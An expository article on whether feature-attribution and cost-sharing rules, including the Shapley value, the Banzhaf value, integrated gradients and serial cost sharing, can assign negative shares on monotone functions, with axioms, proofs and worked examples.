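# Whether feature-attribution rules can give negative values on monotone functions

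## What a negative attribution on a monotone function means

Feature attribution explains one output of a mathematical model by dividing that output among the model's inputs, or features. For example, if a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns a credit score of 640, an attribution rule gives each of the three features a share of those points. The best-known attribution rules, including the Shapley value of 1953, adapt earlier rules that economists and game theorists used to divide joint costs and winnings.

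People often know in advance which way a model's output should move when an input changes. In a sensible model of default risk, for example, the output never falls as missed payments rise. Some attribution rules with otherwise respectable properties can still give missed payments a negative share in such a model, where one would expect zero or more. A reader who sees the negative number may conclude that the model has learned something perverse. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on the rule and on what exactly counts as the wrong sign.

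### The attribution problem

Suppose a function f takes n features and returns one number. A feature-attribution rule explains the value of f at an input x = (x1, ..., xn) by comparing it with the value at a reference point, the baseline x'. The rule assigns each feature a number, called its attribution, as that feature's share of the difference f(x) − f(x').

The baseline is a choice, and it can change the sign of an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual options: a point with every feature at zero, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. If a model adds a fixed price per square metre, a flat of 100 square metres gets a positive attribution for its size against a baseline of 80 and a negative one against a baseline of 150, and neither is wrong.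 For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features they cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what they can act on.

An axiom is a property that a rule must have for every function, input and baseline, and rules differ in which axioms they satisfy. The most basic axiom is completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x'). If the score is 600 at the baseline and 640 at the input, the attributions must sum to 40. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and the cost-sharing literature calls it budget balance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of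 −5 means that the feature accounts for a drop of 5 units in the output from baseline to input.

Multiplying each feature's change by the function's slope at the input, without regard to the axioms, can give attributions that add up to far more than the function's total change. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. A firm's spending on a foreign part is the product of the quantity it buys, the unit price and the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Slopes at the final point give 18 to quantity, 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about one and a half times the actual increase.

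Other common axioms in the literature include linearity, dummy and symmetry. Linearity means that the attribution for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For example, if a bank averages the scores of two models, income's attribution in the averaged score is the average of its attributions in the two models. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on, such as x2 in f(x1, x2) = x1². Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal input values and equal baseline values. For example, when f = x1·x2 and both features go from 0 to 3, the output rises by 9 and each feature gets 4.5.

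Affine scale invariance requires that all attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, temperature readings are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the model is adjusted to compute the same output from the new numbers. Formally, one replaces feature i by c·xi + d at both the input and the baseline and adjusts the function to undo the conversion. Sun and Sundararajan allow only a positive c, while Sundararajan and Najmi also allow a negative one, which reverses the feature's scale.

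### Which way the feature moved

A function is monotone if its output never falls when any feature rises. It is monotone in feature i if this holds for that feature, regardless of how the output responds to the others. The function x1 − x2 is monotone in x1 only. With baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), x2 gets an attribution of −1, as expected, because raising x2 lowers the output.

Even a function that is monotone in every feature can give a feature a negative attribution. Take f = 2x1 + x2, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,−1), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Three of the axioms force attributions of 2 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2. Linearity lets us attribute 2x1 and x2 separately and add the results. The dummy axiom gives feature 2 nothing from 2x1 and feature 1 nothing from x2, so completeness assigns the full change in each term to the feature it contains. Feature 2's attribution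 is negative because f increases with feature 2, and feature 2 decreased, which lowered the output. This negative attribution is harmless, and any account of the puzzle must first set it aside.

Sun and Sundararajan's axiom of conditional nonnegativity accounts for the direction in which a feature moves from its baseline value. Suppose f never decreases as feature i increases between baseline and input. Then the attribution of feature i must be zero or more if the feature's input value is at or above its baseline value, and zero or less if it is at or below. If the two values are equal, both conditions apply, so the attribution must be zero.

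Another way to remove the effect of direction is to divide the attribution of feature i by xi − x'i, the signed change in that feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this quotient, the per-unit attribution. In the example, feature 2 has a per-unit attribution of −1 divided by −1, which is 1 and equals its coefficient in the function. For a feature that has changed, conditional nonnegativity means that the per-unit attribution is never negative when the function is monotone in that feature.

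A third formulation concerns how the function changes between the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call f non-decreasing from baseline to input if its value never falls along any path between the two points on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. This means that moving any feature closer to its input value never lowers the output. The condition differs from monotonicity. The function 2x1 + x2 is monotone but fails the condition at the input (1,−1), because taking x2 from 0 to −1 lowers the output. The function 2x1 − x2 is not monotone but passes at the same input, with attributions of 2 and 1. A monotone function always passes when every feature is at or above its baseline value. The non-decreasing positivity axiom forbids negative attributions when f is non-decreasing from baseline to input. It applies only if the condition holds for every feature, whereas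 conditional nonnegativity also covers x1 in a function like x1 − x2.

Affine scale invariance connects these formulations, at least in the version that allows a negative c. If we substitute y2 = −x2 in the example, the function becomes 2x1 − y2 and the input becomes (1,1). Feature 2 still gets −1, but now because it increased and the function decreases in y2. Sundararajan and Najmi use this substitution in a proof to turn any attribution problem into one in which no feature has decreased.

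Applied work often omits the direction of the change from the baseline. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, states that if the slope of f in feature i is never negative, the attribution of feature i is not negative. The paper's example is the probability of default, which rises with the number of past-due payments. Omitting the direction does no harm when the baseline is zero past-due payments, since nobody can have fewer. If the baseline were the population average, the condition would fail for every borrower with fewer past-due payments than average, whose attribution should be negative because having fewer lowers the probability of default.

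A negative attribution is therefore puzzling only when the function is monotone in the feature and the feature did not move down. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the argument for 2x1 + x2 works for any sum of one-feature functions, f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn). Linearity, dummy and completeness force the attribution of feature i to be fi(xi) − fi(x'i), which cannot be negative if fi never falls and the feature did not go down. So a rule that satisfies those three axioms can give such a negative attribution only where features interact, as quantity and price do in a product.

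### Negative, falling, or against the slope

Complaints that an attribution has the wrong sign mix up at least three questions. The first is whether the attribution can be negative at all when the function is monotone in the feature and the feature did not decrease. The second is whether the attribution can fall as the feature's own value rises. The demand monotonicity axiom rules this out by requiring that, for a function monotone in feature i, raising xi with everything else fixed never lowers the attribution of feature i. The third is whether the sign of the attribution matches the slope of the function at the input.

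Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, distinguish the first two with examples from finance. They use FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text, and combine its outputs into a score from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94, against about −0.04 for a neutral baseline sentence. Their rule, a version of the Shapley value that replaces absent words with baseline words, gives 0.95 to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". They expect "strong" to raise the score in any context, so its attribution should be positive, and it is. They have no such expectation about "for this quarter", so its −0.02 is not a problem. When they replace "strong" with the weaker "stable", the word's attribution drops to 0.57, which is consistent with demand monotonicity.

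If a rule gives zero to any feature at its baseline value, demand monotonicity rules out negative attributions on monotone functions, because a feature's attribution starts at zero and never falls as the feature rises to its input value. The converse fails. An example is f = min(x1, x2) with baseline (0,0), under integrated gradients, a rule that adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. As Sundararajan and Najmi note, this rule attributes the whole change in a minimum to the smaller feature. At the input (1,2), feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. If x1 rises to 3, feature 2 becomes the smaller one, so it gets 2 and feature 1 gets 0. Raising feature 1 has lowered its attribution from 1 to 0, even though no attribution was ever negative.

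A feature's attribution can also both fall as the feature rises and become negative. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with f = 100x + y and three equally likely data points, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). They use a different version of the Shapley value, which fills in absent features by averaging over the data points that match the input on the features present. At x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 takes the attribution of y from about 16.1 to about −7.9, although the function rises with y everywhere. They warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that the function is non-monotone. Since f is a plain sum, the earlier argument implies that this rule must break at least one of the three axioms, and they show separately that it can break both dummy and linearity.

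An attribution's sign can also differ from the slope's, because the slope describes the function at one point and an attribution compares two. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Let f = x1(3 − x1), with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. The output goes from 0 to 2, so the attribution is 2, but the slope at the input is −1 because the function rises and then starts to fall before reaching the input. In 2x1 + x2 at (1,−1), the slope in feature 2 is positive, at 1, and the attribution is −1. When the features are words, as in Chen and Guo's sentences, there is no slope to compare with.

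This matters for anyone who uses attribution signs to audit a model. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) audits a house-price model by measuring how often normalised attributions from comparisons of two houses have the expected sign. The expected sign is positive for floor area and building grade and negative for traffic noise. The paper treats a high rate as evidence that the model has learned sensible relationships. It is some evidence, but the function x1(3 − x1) would pass at the input 2 without being monotone, and a monotone model could fail if the attribution rule does not guarantee the sign.

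### Sharing a cost

The reason a negative attribution should be objectionable, and not just unexpected, is clearest in cost sharing, the setting from which several of the axioms come. In a cost-sharing problem, each agent demands some quantity of a good or service, and together the agents pay the cost of supplying them all. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as a special case of attribution in which agents are features, an agent's demand is the feature's value, the joint cost is the output of f, and the cost shares are the attributions. The baseline is zero, meaning that nobody demands anything. Demands are never negative, and the cost never falls when someone demands more.

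Suppose two villages share a water supply that costs 10, and the cost is divided into 12 and −2. The shares add up correctly, but the second village is paid to take water that can only have added to the bill, and the first pays more than the cost of supplying both. Similarly, whenever one feature has a negative attribution, completeness makes the other attributions sum to more than the whole change in the output.

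Economists have often ruled out negative cost shares before stating any axioms. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, take non-negative shares as part of their setting. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that the model in Eric Friedman's 2004 paper on cost sharing does the same. It defines a rule as returning non-negative shares, on the grounds that an agent's demand can only increase the cost. By contrast, Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, treat demand monotonicity as one of four optional requirements. Another is scale invariance, the change-of-units axiom without a shift of the zero point. Each of the three methods in their title satisfies only some of the four.

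Attribution in machine learning drops most of these restrictions. The baseline can lie anywhere, features can decrease from their baseline values, and the function can fall as well as rise. Sun and Sundararajan therefore conclude that negative cost shares "do not make sense" but negative attributions sometimes do. They are right, and completeness requires at least one negative attribution when the function's value is lower at the input than at the baseline. But a rule whose definition allows negative attributions for functions that fall also allows them for functions that only rise, unless some axiom rules them out.

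## Rules for coalition games, from 1953

In coalition games, the standard axioms already rule out negative attributions on monotone functions, although none of them is stated in terms of signs. A player in these games is either in or out and does not demand a quantity. A coalition game has n players and a function v that assigns a number, called the worth, to every subset of the players, or coalition. The empty coalition is worth zero, and N is the coalition of all players. An attribution rule divides v(N) among the players, so completeness requires their shares to sum to v(N).

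When player i joins a coalition S, the coalition's worth changes from v(S) to v(S∪i). Player i's marginal contribution to S is v(S∪i) − v(S). A game is monotone if no player makes a negative marginal contribution to any coalition.

### The Shapley value

Suppose that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each of them takes the marginal contribution they make on arrival. The Shapley value gives each player the average of this amount over all n! orders:

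Sh_i(v) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S∪i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in s! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders.

Yokote's *Essays on variants of the Shapley value* uses an example from Hervé Moulin. Three flats, on the second, third and fourth floors, must pay for a lift. A lift to the second floor costs $5,000, one that also serves the third costs $10,000, and one that serves all the floors costs $40,000. Suppose the highest flat served determines the cost. The second-floor flat then adds $5,000 to the cost if it arrives first and nothing otherwise, so it pays the average over all orders of arrival, about $1,667. The third-floor flat pays about $4,167 and the fourth-floor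 flat about $34,167.

A player's Shapley value is an average of its marginal contributions, each weighted by a positive probability, so it cannot be negative if none of those contributions is negative. This holds even if other players do harm. Baseline Shapley applies the same formula to a model, setting absent features to their baseline values, so it has the same guarantee.

Shapley also proved that no other rule satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. Basteck and Huettner (2023) restate the theorem in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*. In a coalition game, dummy applies to a player whose marginal contributions are all zero, and symmetry applies to two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Malawski (2012) notes in *"Procedural" values for cooperative games* that, for complete linear rules, symmetry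 is equivalent to requiring that players keep their shares when they are renamed.

A short proof shows what determines the sign of player i's share. By linearity, the share is a weighted sum of the worths of all the coalitions. For any non-empty coalition S without i, there is a game in which S and S∪i are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Player i contributes nothing in this game, so the dummy axiom requires the weights on v(S∪i) and v(S) to cancel. The two worths therefore affect i's share only through their difference, which makes the share a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions. By symmetry, the weight on a marginal contribution, p_s, depends only on the size of S.

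Nothing so far prevents p_s from being negative. Completeness does. Add up all n shares and look at a coalition T with t players, where t is less than n. The worth of T has weight p_(t−1) in the share of each of its t members, and weight −p_t in the share of each of the n − t players outside it. Since the shares must sum to v(N) in every game, these weights cancel:

t · p_(t−1) = (n − t) · p_t

The weights on the worth of N must sum to 1 across the n players, so p_(n−1) = 1/n. Each weight from p_(n−2) down to p_0 is a positive multiple of the one before it. With three players, p_2 is 1/3, p_1 is 1/6 and p_0 is 1/3. These are the weights in Shapley's formula. The four axioms together guarantee that these weights are positive, and removing an axiom may remove that guarantee.

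### Without dummy

A society might drop the dummy axiom so that it can give something to members who cannot contribute. But without the axiom, a rule can also assign a negative value to a player who contributes nothing.

Equal sharing of non-separable contributions can give negative values on monotone functions. Funaki and Koriyama (2025) define this rule in *Deriving Egalitarian and Proportional Principles from Individual Monotonicity*. It first gives each player v(N) − v(N without i), the amount lost if that player left, then divides the rest of v(N) equally. This remainder may be negative. The rule is complete, linear and symmetric.

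In one three-player game, a coalition is worth 1 if it includes both players 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 adds nothing to any coalition. Players 2 and 3 are both indispensable, so the rule credits each of them with 1. These credits exceed the available worth by 1, so the rule subtracts 1/3 from every player, which leaves shares of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The game is monotone, but player 1 gets a negative share because the rule gave the other two too much credit.

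A rule that starts from what players achieve alone can also give a player a negative share. Under this rule, which Funaki and Koriyama call the center of the imputation set, each player gets v(i) plus an equal part of the remainder. If the worth is 1 whenever player 2 or player 3 is present, those two players are each worth 1 alone. The individual worths then add up to 1 more than the total, as before, and the shares are again (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

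### A test for the sign

Not every rule without dummy has this problem, and a simple test identifies many that do not. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, proves that every complete, linear and symmetric rule has the form

φ_i(v) = (1/n) Σ b_s · [A_s − B_s]

Here A_s is the average worth of the s-player coalitions that contain i, and B_s is the average worth of those that do not. The sum runs over sizes s from 1 to n, and b_1, ..., b_n are fixed numbers with b_n = 1. At s = n no coalition leaves i out, so the term is v(N). If every b_s is 1, the formula gives the Shapley value. Since b_s only multiplies the worths of s-player coalitions, any such rule is the Shapley value of a rescaled game in which each s-player coalition S has worth b_s·v(S).

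The proof starts from games in which a single coalition T is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The members of T are interchangeable, and so are the players outside it, so the only unknowns are a member's share and an outsider's share. Unless T is N, all the players' shares must sum to zero, so one unknown determines the other. By symmetry, the remaining unknown is the same for all coalitions of the same size. Any game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so by linearity the shares in them determine the rule on every game. A rule therefore has n − 1 free numbers, one for each coalition size below n.

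To see how large b_s can be, pick a size s below n and a player i. Let a coalition be worth 1 if it has more than s members, or if it has exactly s members and i is not one of them. All other coalitions are worth 0. The game is monotone, and player i contributes nothing to any coalition. In Housman's formula, A_m and B_m are equal for every size m below n except s, where A_s is 0 and B_s is 1. The term for N adds 1, so player i gets

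(1 − b_s) / n

If any b_s is greater than 1, this share is negative. Equal sharing of non-separable contributions has b_(n−1) = n − 1 and b_s = 0 for every smaller size s. With three players, b_2 is 2, and the game just described, with s = 2 and i = 1, is the one in which player 1 got −1/3. With two players, b_1 is 1, so the rule coincides with the Shapley value and gives no negative shares on monotone games.

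So no b_s may exceed 1. If every b_s is also at least 0, the rule never gives a negative share in a monotone game. The clearest argument for this comes from Malawski's procedural values. As in Shapley's story, the players arrive in a random order, but each keeps a fraction of their marginal contribution, fixed by their place in the order, and gives the rest to players who arrived earlier. The first player keeps everything. In a monotone game no marginal contribution is negative, and a player's share is an average of pieces of these contributions, so it cannot be negative.

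Malawski proves that a procedural value depends only on the fraction kept at each place in the order, not on how the earlier arrivals divide the rest. They could split it equally or give it all to the first player, and the average shares would be the same, because every earlier player is equally likely to hold each earlier place. In the game used above to test b_s, a procedural value gives player i (1 − k)/n, where k is the fraction kept by the player who arrives at place s + 1. Comparing this with (1 − b_s)/n shows that b_s = k. Any choice of numbers b_s between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to a procedure.

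Several well-known rules fit on this scale. Equal division gives every player v(N)/n and has b_s = 0 for s below n, since newcomers keep nothing. An egalitarian Shapley value is a weighted average of equal division, with weight α, and the Shapley value, so b_s is 1 − α. The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, divides each marginal contribution equally among the newcomer and everyone already present, so b_s is 1/(s + 1).

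Malawski compares rules on a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 on their own. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 5, players 1 and 3 are worth 7, players 2 and 3 are worth 8, and all three are worth 12. The table also includes the rule that fails the test, and its last column covers the earlier game in which player 1 contributes nothing.

| Rule | b_s for s below n | Shares in Malawski's game | Player 1's share if only 2 and 3 matter |
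|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 2.83, 3.83, 5.33 | 0 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.42, 3.92, 4.67 | 1/6 |
| Solidarity value | 1/(s + 1) | 3.53, 3.94, 4.53 | 2/9 |
| Equal division | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 1/3 |
| Equal sharing of non-separable contributions | n − 1 at s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 2.67, 3.67, 5.67 | −1/3 |

In Malawski's game, the last rule gives shares close to the Shapley value. A rule that lacks the guarantee may still give sensible signs in most games one tries. Mixing it with equal division restores the guarantee, but only if equal division has a weight of at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three players and 8/9 for ten.

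The lower limit of 0 has a different purpose. Housman proves that b_s must be at least 0 for every s to guarantee that a player who adds at least as much as another to every coalition gets at least as much. He calls this guarantee player monotonicity, and others call it fair treatment. With two players and b_1 = −1, for example, player 1 gets [v(N) − v(1) + v(2)]/2, which is player 2's Shapley value, and player 2 gets player 1's. Both shares are still nonnegative in a monotone game, but each player is rewarded for what the other contributes.

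The two limits together agree with the published results. Malawski characterises the procedural values as the complete, linear and symmetric rules that satisfy weak monotonicity and coalitional monotonicity. Weak monotonicity, a name he takes from Robert Weber, requires non-negative shares in monotone games. Coalitional monotonicity requires that raising the worth of one coalition never lowers a member's share. *On a family of values for TU-games generalizing the Shapley value* (Radzik and Driessen, 2013) studies the same family using fair treatment and monotonicity. Without coalitional monotonicity, Malawski's procedures must also let players pass their contributions to later arrivals, as in the two-player swap, where each player gives everything to the other.

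These guarantees hold only if the whole game is monotone, whereas a player's Shapley value is nonnegative as long as that player never lowers a coalition's value, even if others do. Suppose player 1 adds 1 to every coalition and player 2 subtracts 3. The total is −2, so equal division gives each player −1, even though player 1 raises the value of every coalition. The Shapley value gives player 1 a value of 1 and player 2 a value of −3.

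Any linear rule that protects individual players in this way must satisfy dummy. If player i contributes nothing in a game v, then i does no harm in v or in −v, the game with the sign of every worth reversed, so i's share cannot be negative in either game. By linearity the two shares are opposites, so both must be zero. Conditional nonnegativity, which covers one feature regardless of the others, is therefore a much stronger condition for linear rules than non-decreasing positivity. Among complete, linear and symmetric rules, only the Shapley value protects individual players, while every procedural value is non-negative on monotone games.

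### Without completeness

If we keep the dummy axiom but give up completeness, the first half of the uniqueness proof still works, so a linear rule still gives each player a weighted sum of their marginal contributions. But the equation that determined the weights came from completeness, and without it some weights can be negative.

Two players are enough to show this. Let the rule give player i

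2[v(N) − v(j)] − v(i)

where j is the other player. This is twice i's marginal contribution to j, minus i's marginal contribution to the empty coalition. The rule is linear and symmetric. It also satisfies dummy, and even a stronger version in which a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition gets exactly c, since 2c − c = c. Now let every non-empty coalition be worth 1. Either player alone achieves everything, nobody ever does harm, and the rule gives each player −1.

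Weber's 1988 theorem concerns rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the stronger version of dummy, and monotonicity. Monotonicity forbids a negative share for a player who never lowers a coalition's value, so the theorem excludes by assumption any rule that gives negative values on monotone functions. Under the rules it covers, each player's share is a weighted average of their marginal contributions, with non-negative weights that depend only on the size of the coalition and sum to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the theorem in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*.

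The non-negative weights are the monotonicity axiom in another form. For any coalition T without player i, consider the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and at least one more player, and 0 otherwise. Player i contributes 1 to T and nothing to any other coalition, so i's share equals the weight on T. The game is monotone, so the axiom requires that share, and therefore the weight, to be non-negative. Because the theorem assumes non-negative shares on monotone games, it is not evidence that the other axioms imply them. Friedman's theorem on paths, for continuous demands, relies on the same kind of assumption.

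The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in a 1965 article on weighted voting, is an incomplete rule that still gives the right signs. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other n−1 players, with equal weight on each. This is the player's expected marginal contribution if each of the others tosses a fair coin to decide whether to join first. Because all the weights are positive, a player whose marginal contributions are never negative never gets a negative share.

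Suppose player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has a matching pair and 0 otherwise. Player 1 adds 1 to three of the four coalitions of the other players, so player 1's Banzhaf value is 3/4. Players 2 and 3 each add 1 only when player 1 is present and the other right glove is absent, so their values are 1/4 each. The three values sum to 5/4, although the three players together are worth 1. The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

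Both rules belong to a larger family, the semivalues. To compute one, we draw a number t between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution, let each of the other players join with probability t, and average i's marginal contribution. If t is always 1/2, the result is the Banzhaf value, and if every t is equally likely, it is the Shapley value. Every semivalue has non-negative weights, but only the Shapley value is complete. Li and colleagues report that other semivalues often do better than the Shapley value in practical tasks. The sum of the shares does not matter when we only want to rank the players. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for instance, used the Banzhaf value in 2024 to find which parts of a text led a language model to make a statement.

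### Without linearity

Linearity is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt on grounds of fairness. Basteck and Huettner consider additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games, technically desirable but less normatively appealing than the other axioms. They replace it with two conditions that prevent groups of players from profiting by misreporting their contributions, and show that the Shapley value is still the only possible rule, except in games with exactly two players. H. Peyton Young had already shown in 1985, without assuming linearity, that the Shapley value is the only complete and symmetric rule under which a player's share never falls unless one of their marginal contributions falls.

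Li and colleagues gave up linearity to get better rankings. They judge a ranking by adding the players one at a time, from the highest share to the lowest, and summing the coalition's worth after each addition. They call this sum the inclusion AUC, for area under the curve. A high sum means the ranking puts the most useful players first.

A linear rule has a weakness on this measure. If a game has a Shapley value of zero for every player, adding it to another game leaves all the shares unchanged. Yokote gives the dimension of the space of such games as 2^n − 1 − n, so with ten players they account for 1,013 of the 1,023 dimensions of the space of all games. Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, adding one of these games can change which rankings are best while the Shapley value stays the same. They also found two four-player games where the Shapley value produces the best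 possible ranking for each game but the worst for their sum.

Their replacement approximates the game by giving each player i a fixed worth x_i and setting a coalition's worth to a constant plus the sum of its members' x_i. For most games no such numbers fit exactly. The p-norm rule chooses the constant and the x_i that make the errors over all 2^n coalitions as small as possible, and gives player i the share x_i. The number p sets how heavily large errors count. At p = 2 the rule minimises the sum of squared errors and gives the Banzhaf value. Least squares also gives the Shapley value if the errors are suitably weighted and the shares must sum to v(N), and some software computes it this way. At p = ∞ only the largest error counts, and if several solutions are equally good, the rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squared shares.

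Li and colleagues prove that, for every p greater than 1, including infinity, a player who never does harm cannot get a negative share. When n is greater than 2, the rule is linear only at p = 2. The proof for finite p uses the conditions for a best fit. These conditions involve each coalition's error d, which is its actual worth minus its fitted worth, transformed into |d|^(p−1) with the sign of d. The transformed errors sum to zero over the coalitions that contain player j, and also over those that do not.

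Now suppose that adding j never lowers a coalition's worth, but x_j is negative. Adding j to any coalition without it then lowers the fitted worth but not the actual worth, so the error goes up. Because the transformation preserves the order of the errors, the transformed errors must have a larger sum over the coalitions with j than over those without. But both sums are zero, so x_j cannot be negative. This proof does not require linearity.

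The p-norm rules are not complete in general. Li and colleagues also analyse a nonlinear rule that is complete, the egalitarian least core. For a given division of v(N), a coalition's shortfall is what it is worth alone minus the sum of its members' shares. The rule finds the divisions that minimise the largest shortfall and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared shares.

Suppose this rule gave a negative share to a player j who never lowers a coalition's worth. If j joined a coalition, its shortfall would grow, because its worth would not fall but the total of its members' shares would. Every coalition with the largest shortfall would therefore contain j. Raising j's share a little, and lowering everyone else's equally to keep the total fixed, would then reduce the largest shortfall, so the original division would not have been optimal. Non-negativity is therefore compatible with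 completeness, symmetry and dummy even without linearity, and the Shapley value is not the only rule that satisfies all four.

In the glove game, these rules agree on the signs but differ widely in the values. The p-norm rule at p = ∞ gives (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to more than 1. The egalitarian least core gives (1, 0, 0). Player 1 can make a pair with either right-glove owner, player 2 or player 3, so a positive share for one of them would leave player 1 and the other with less than their pair is worth.

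Young's theorem implies that the egalitarian least core must sometimes lower a player's share when none of that player's marginal contributions has fallen. For example, suppose the glove game is changed so that players 1 and 3 together, and all three players together, are worth 0 instead of 1. Player 2's marginal contributions stay the same, but player 2's share rises from 0 to 1/4. Reversing the change therefore lowers the share without lowering any of those contributions. So a rule can guarantee the sign of a share and still make the share depend on factors unrelated to that player's contributions.

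Li and colleagues tested the rankings on 12 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a model of five decision trees and ranked the features for 100 inputs. They compared six nonlinear rules with the Banzhaf value and ten other semivalues, including the Shapley value. A nonlinear rule had the highest average score on 10 of the 12 datasets. Some of the gains were large, such as 27.27 against 24.53 on one dataset, and others were negligible, such as 3.38 against 3.37. No single rule scored highest on every dataset, so a user would not know in advance which one to choose. The results support giving up linearity for rankings, but the experiments did not test whether the shares are more accurate. Three of the four researchers developed another class of nonlinear rules in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) by optimising the inclusion AUC directly.

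## Cost sharing with continuous demands, 1974 to 2004

When agents demand quantities, the axioms of completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy no longer single out one rule or guarantee non-negative shares on monotone functions. A household that wants 3 units of water might have wanted 1 or 2.5, and a rule can use the costs of these smaller demands to divide the actual bill. Rules therefore have far more freedom than when agents can only join or stay out.

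Suppose agent i demands x_i units, and supplying all the demands x = (x_1, ..., x_n) costs C(x), with C(0) = 0. The agents may want different goods, such as water and electricity, or the same good, in which case the cost depends only on the total demand.

### Shares along a path

Shapley's story charges each player for the cost they add on arrival. With quantities, we can instead imagine that supply grows gradually from nothing to the full demands, and that each agent pays for the cost their own units add. A path γ describes this growth. At time t the agents have received the quantities γ(t), which start at zero and end at x. The path method for γ gives agent i the share

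∫ ∂_iC(γ(t)) · r_i(t) dt

Here ∂_iC is agent i's marginal cost, the slope of C as x_i rises, and r_i(t) is how fast agent i's quantity grows at time t.

Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, even if its path doubles back. At each moment the agents' combined payments change at the same rate as the total cost, so over the whole path they add up to C(x). The method is linear because the slope of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their slopes. An agent whose demand never affects the cost has a marginal cost of zero everywhere, so it pays nothing.

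The sign of a share depends on the direction of the path. On a monotone path no agent's quantity ever decreases, so r_i(t) ≥ 0 throughout. If the cost never falls as agent i's demand rises, then ∂_iC ≥ 0 as well, and the integral cannot be negative.

The argument uses only agent i's marginal cost and movement, so agent i's share stays nonnegative even if other agents' demands lower the cost. With a general baseline, a feature that moves down has r_i(t) ≤ 0, so by the same reasoning its attribution is zero or less. Every monotone path method, and any average of such methods, therefore satisfies conditional nonnegativity.

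### Three ways to serve the agents

The three classic methods correspond to three ways of rationing a supply too small for everyone. Moulin (2002) makes this link precise in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* by writing additive cost-sharing methods as integrals of rationing methods.

The Aumann-Shapley method gives every agent the same fraction of their demand at each moment. Its path is the straight line from zero to x, so agent i's quantity grows at the constant speed x_i, and the share is

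AS_i = x_i · ∫ ∂_iC(t·x) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

This is agent i's demand multiplied by the average marginal cost along the line. Integrated gradients is the same formula with an arbitrary baseline x':

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂_if(x' + t·(x − x')) dt

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the underlying theory in 1974, for games with so many players that no single one matters. Four years later, Billera and colleagues used it to set telephone charges (Haimanko 2001, *Cost sharing*). If we treat every unit demanded as a separate player, compute the Shapley value and add up the values of each agent's units, we get a discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley method. When the units are very small, almost any random order serves nearly equal fractions of all the demands as it proceeds, so its path stays close to the straight line from zero to the full demands.

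The Shapley-Shubik method serves the agents one after another, each in full, in a random order. An order is a path along the edges of the box between zero and x. On such a path agent i pays the cost that their demand adds, so the average over all n! orders is the Shapley value of a coalition game:

SS_i = Sh_i(v), with v(S) = C(x_S)

where x_S means that the members of S receive their full demands and everyone else receives nothing. This is baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero. It uses the cost only at the corners of the box.

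Serial cost sharing gives everyone equal quantities until they have what they asked for. At time t agent i has received the smaller of t and x_i, so the share is

Serial_i = ∫ ∂_iC(min(t, x1), ..., min(t, xn)) dt, with t running from 0 to x_i

Moulin and Shenker proposed the method for a single good in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). The agent with the lowest demand, x1, pays 1/n of the cost of n·x1 units. The agent with the next lowest, x2, pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of going from n·x1 to x1 + (n − 1)·x2 units, and so on. The path formula gives the same shares because, at any point on the path, an extra unit costs the same whichever agent receives it, so the agents still receiving units split the increase equally.

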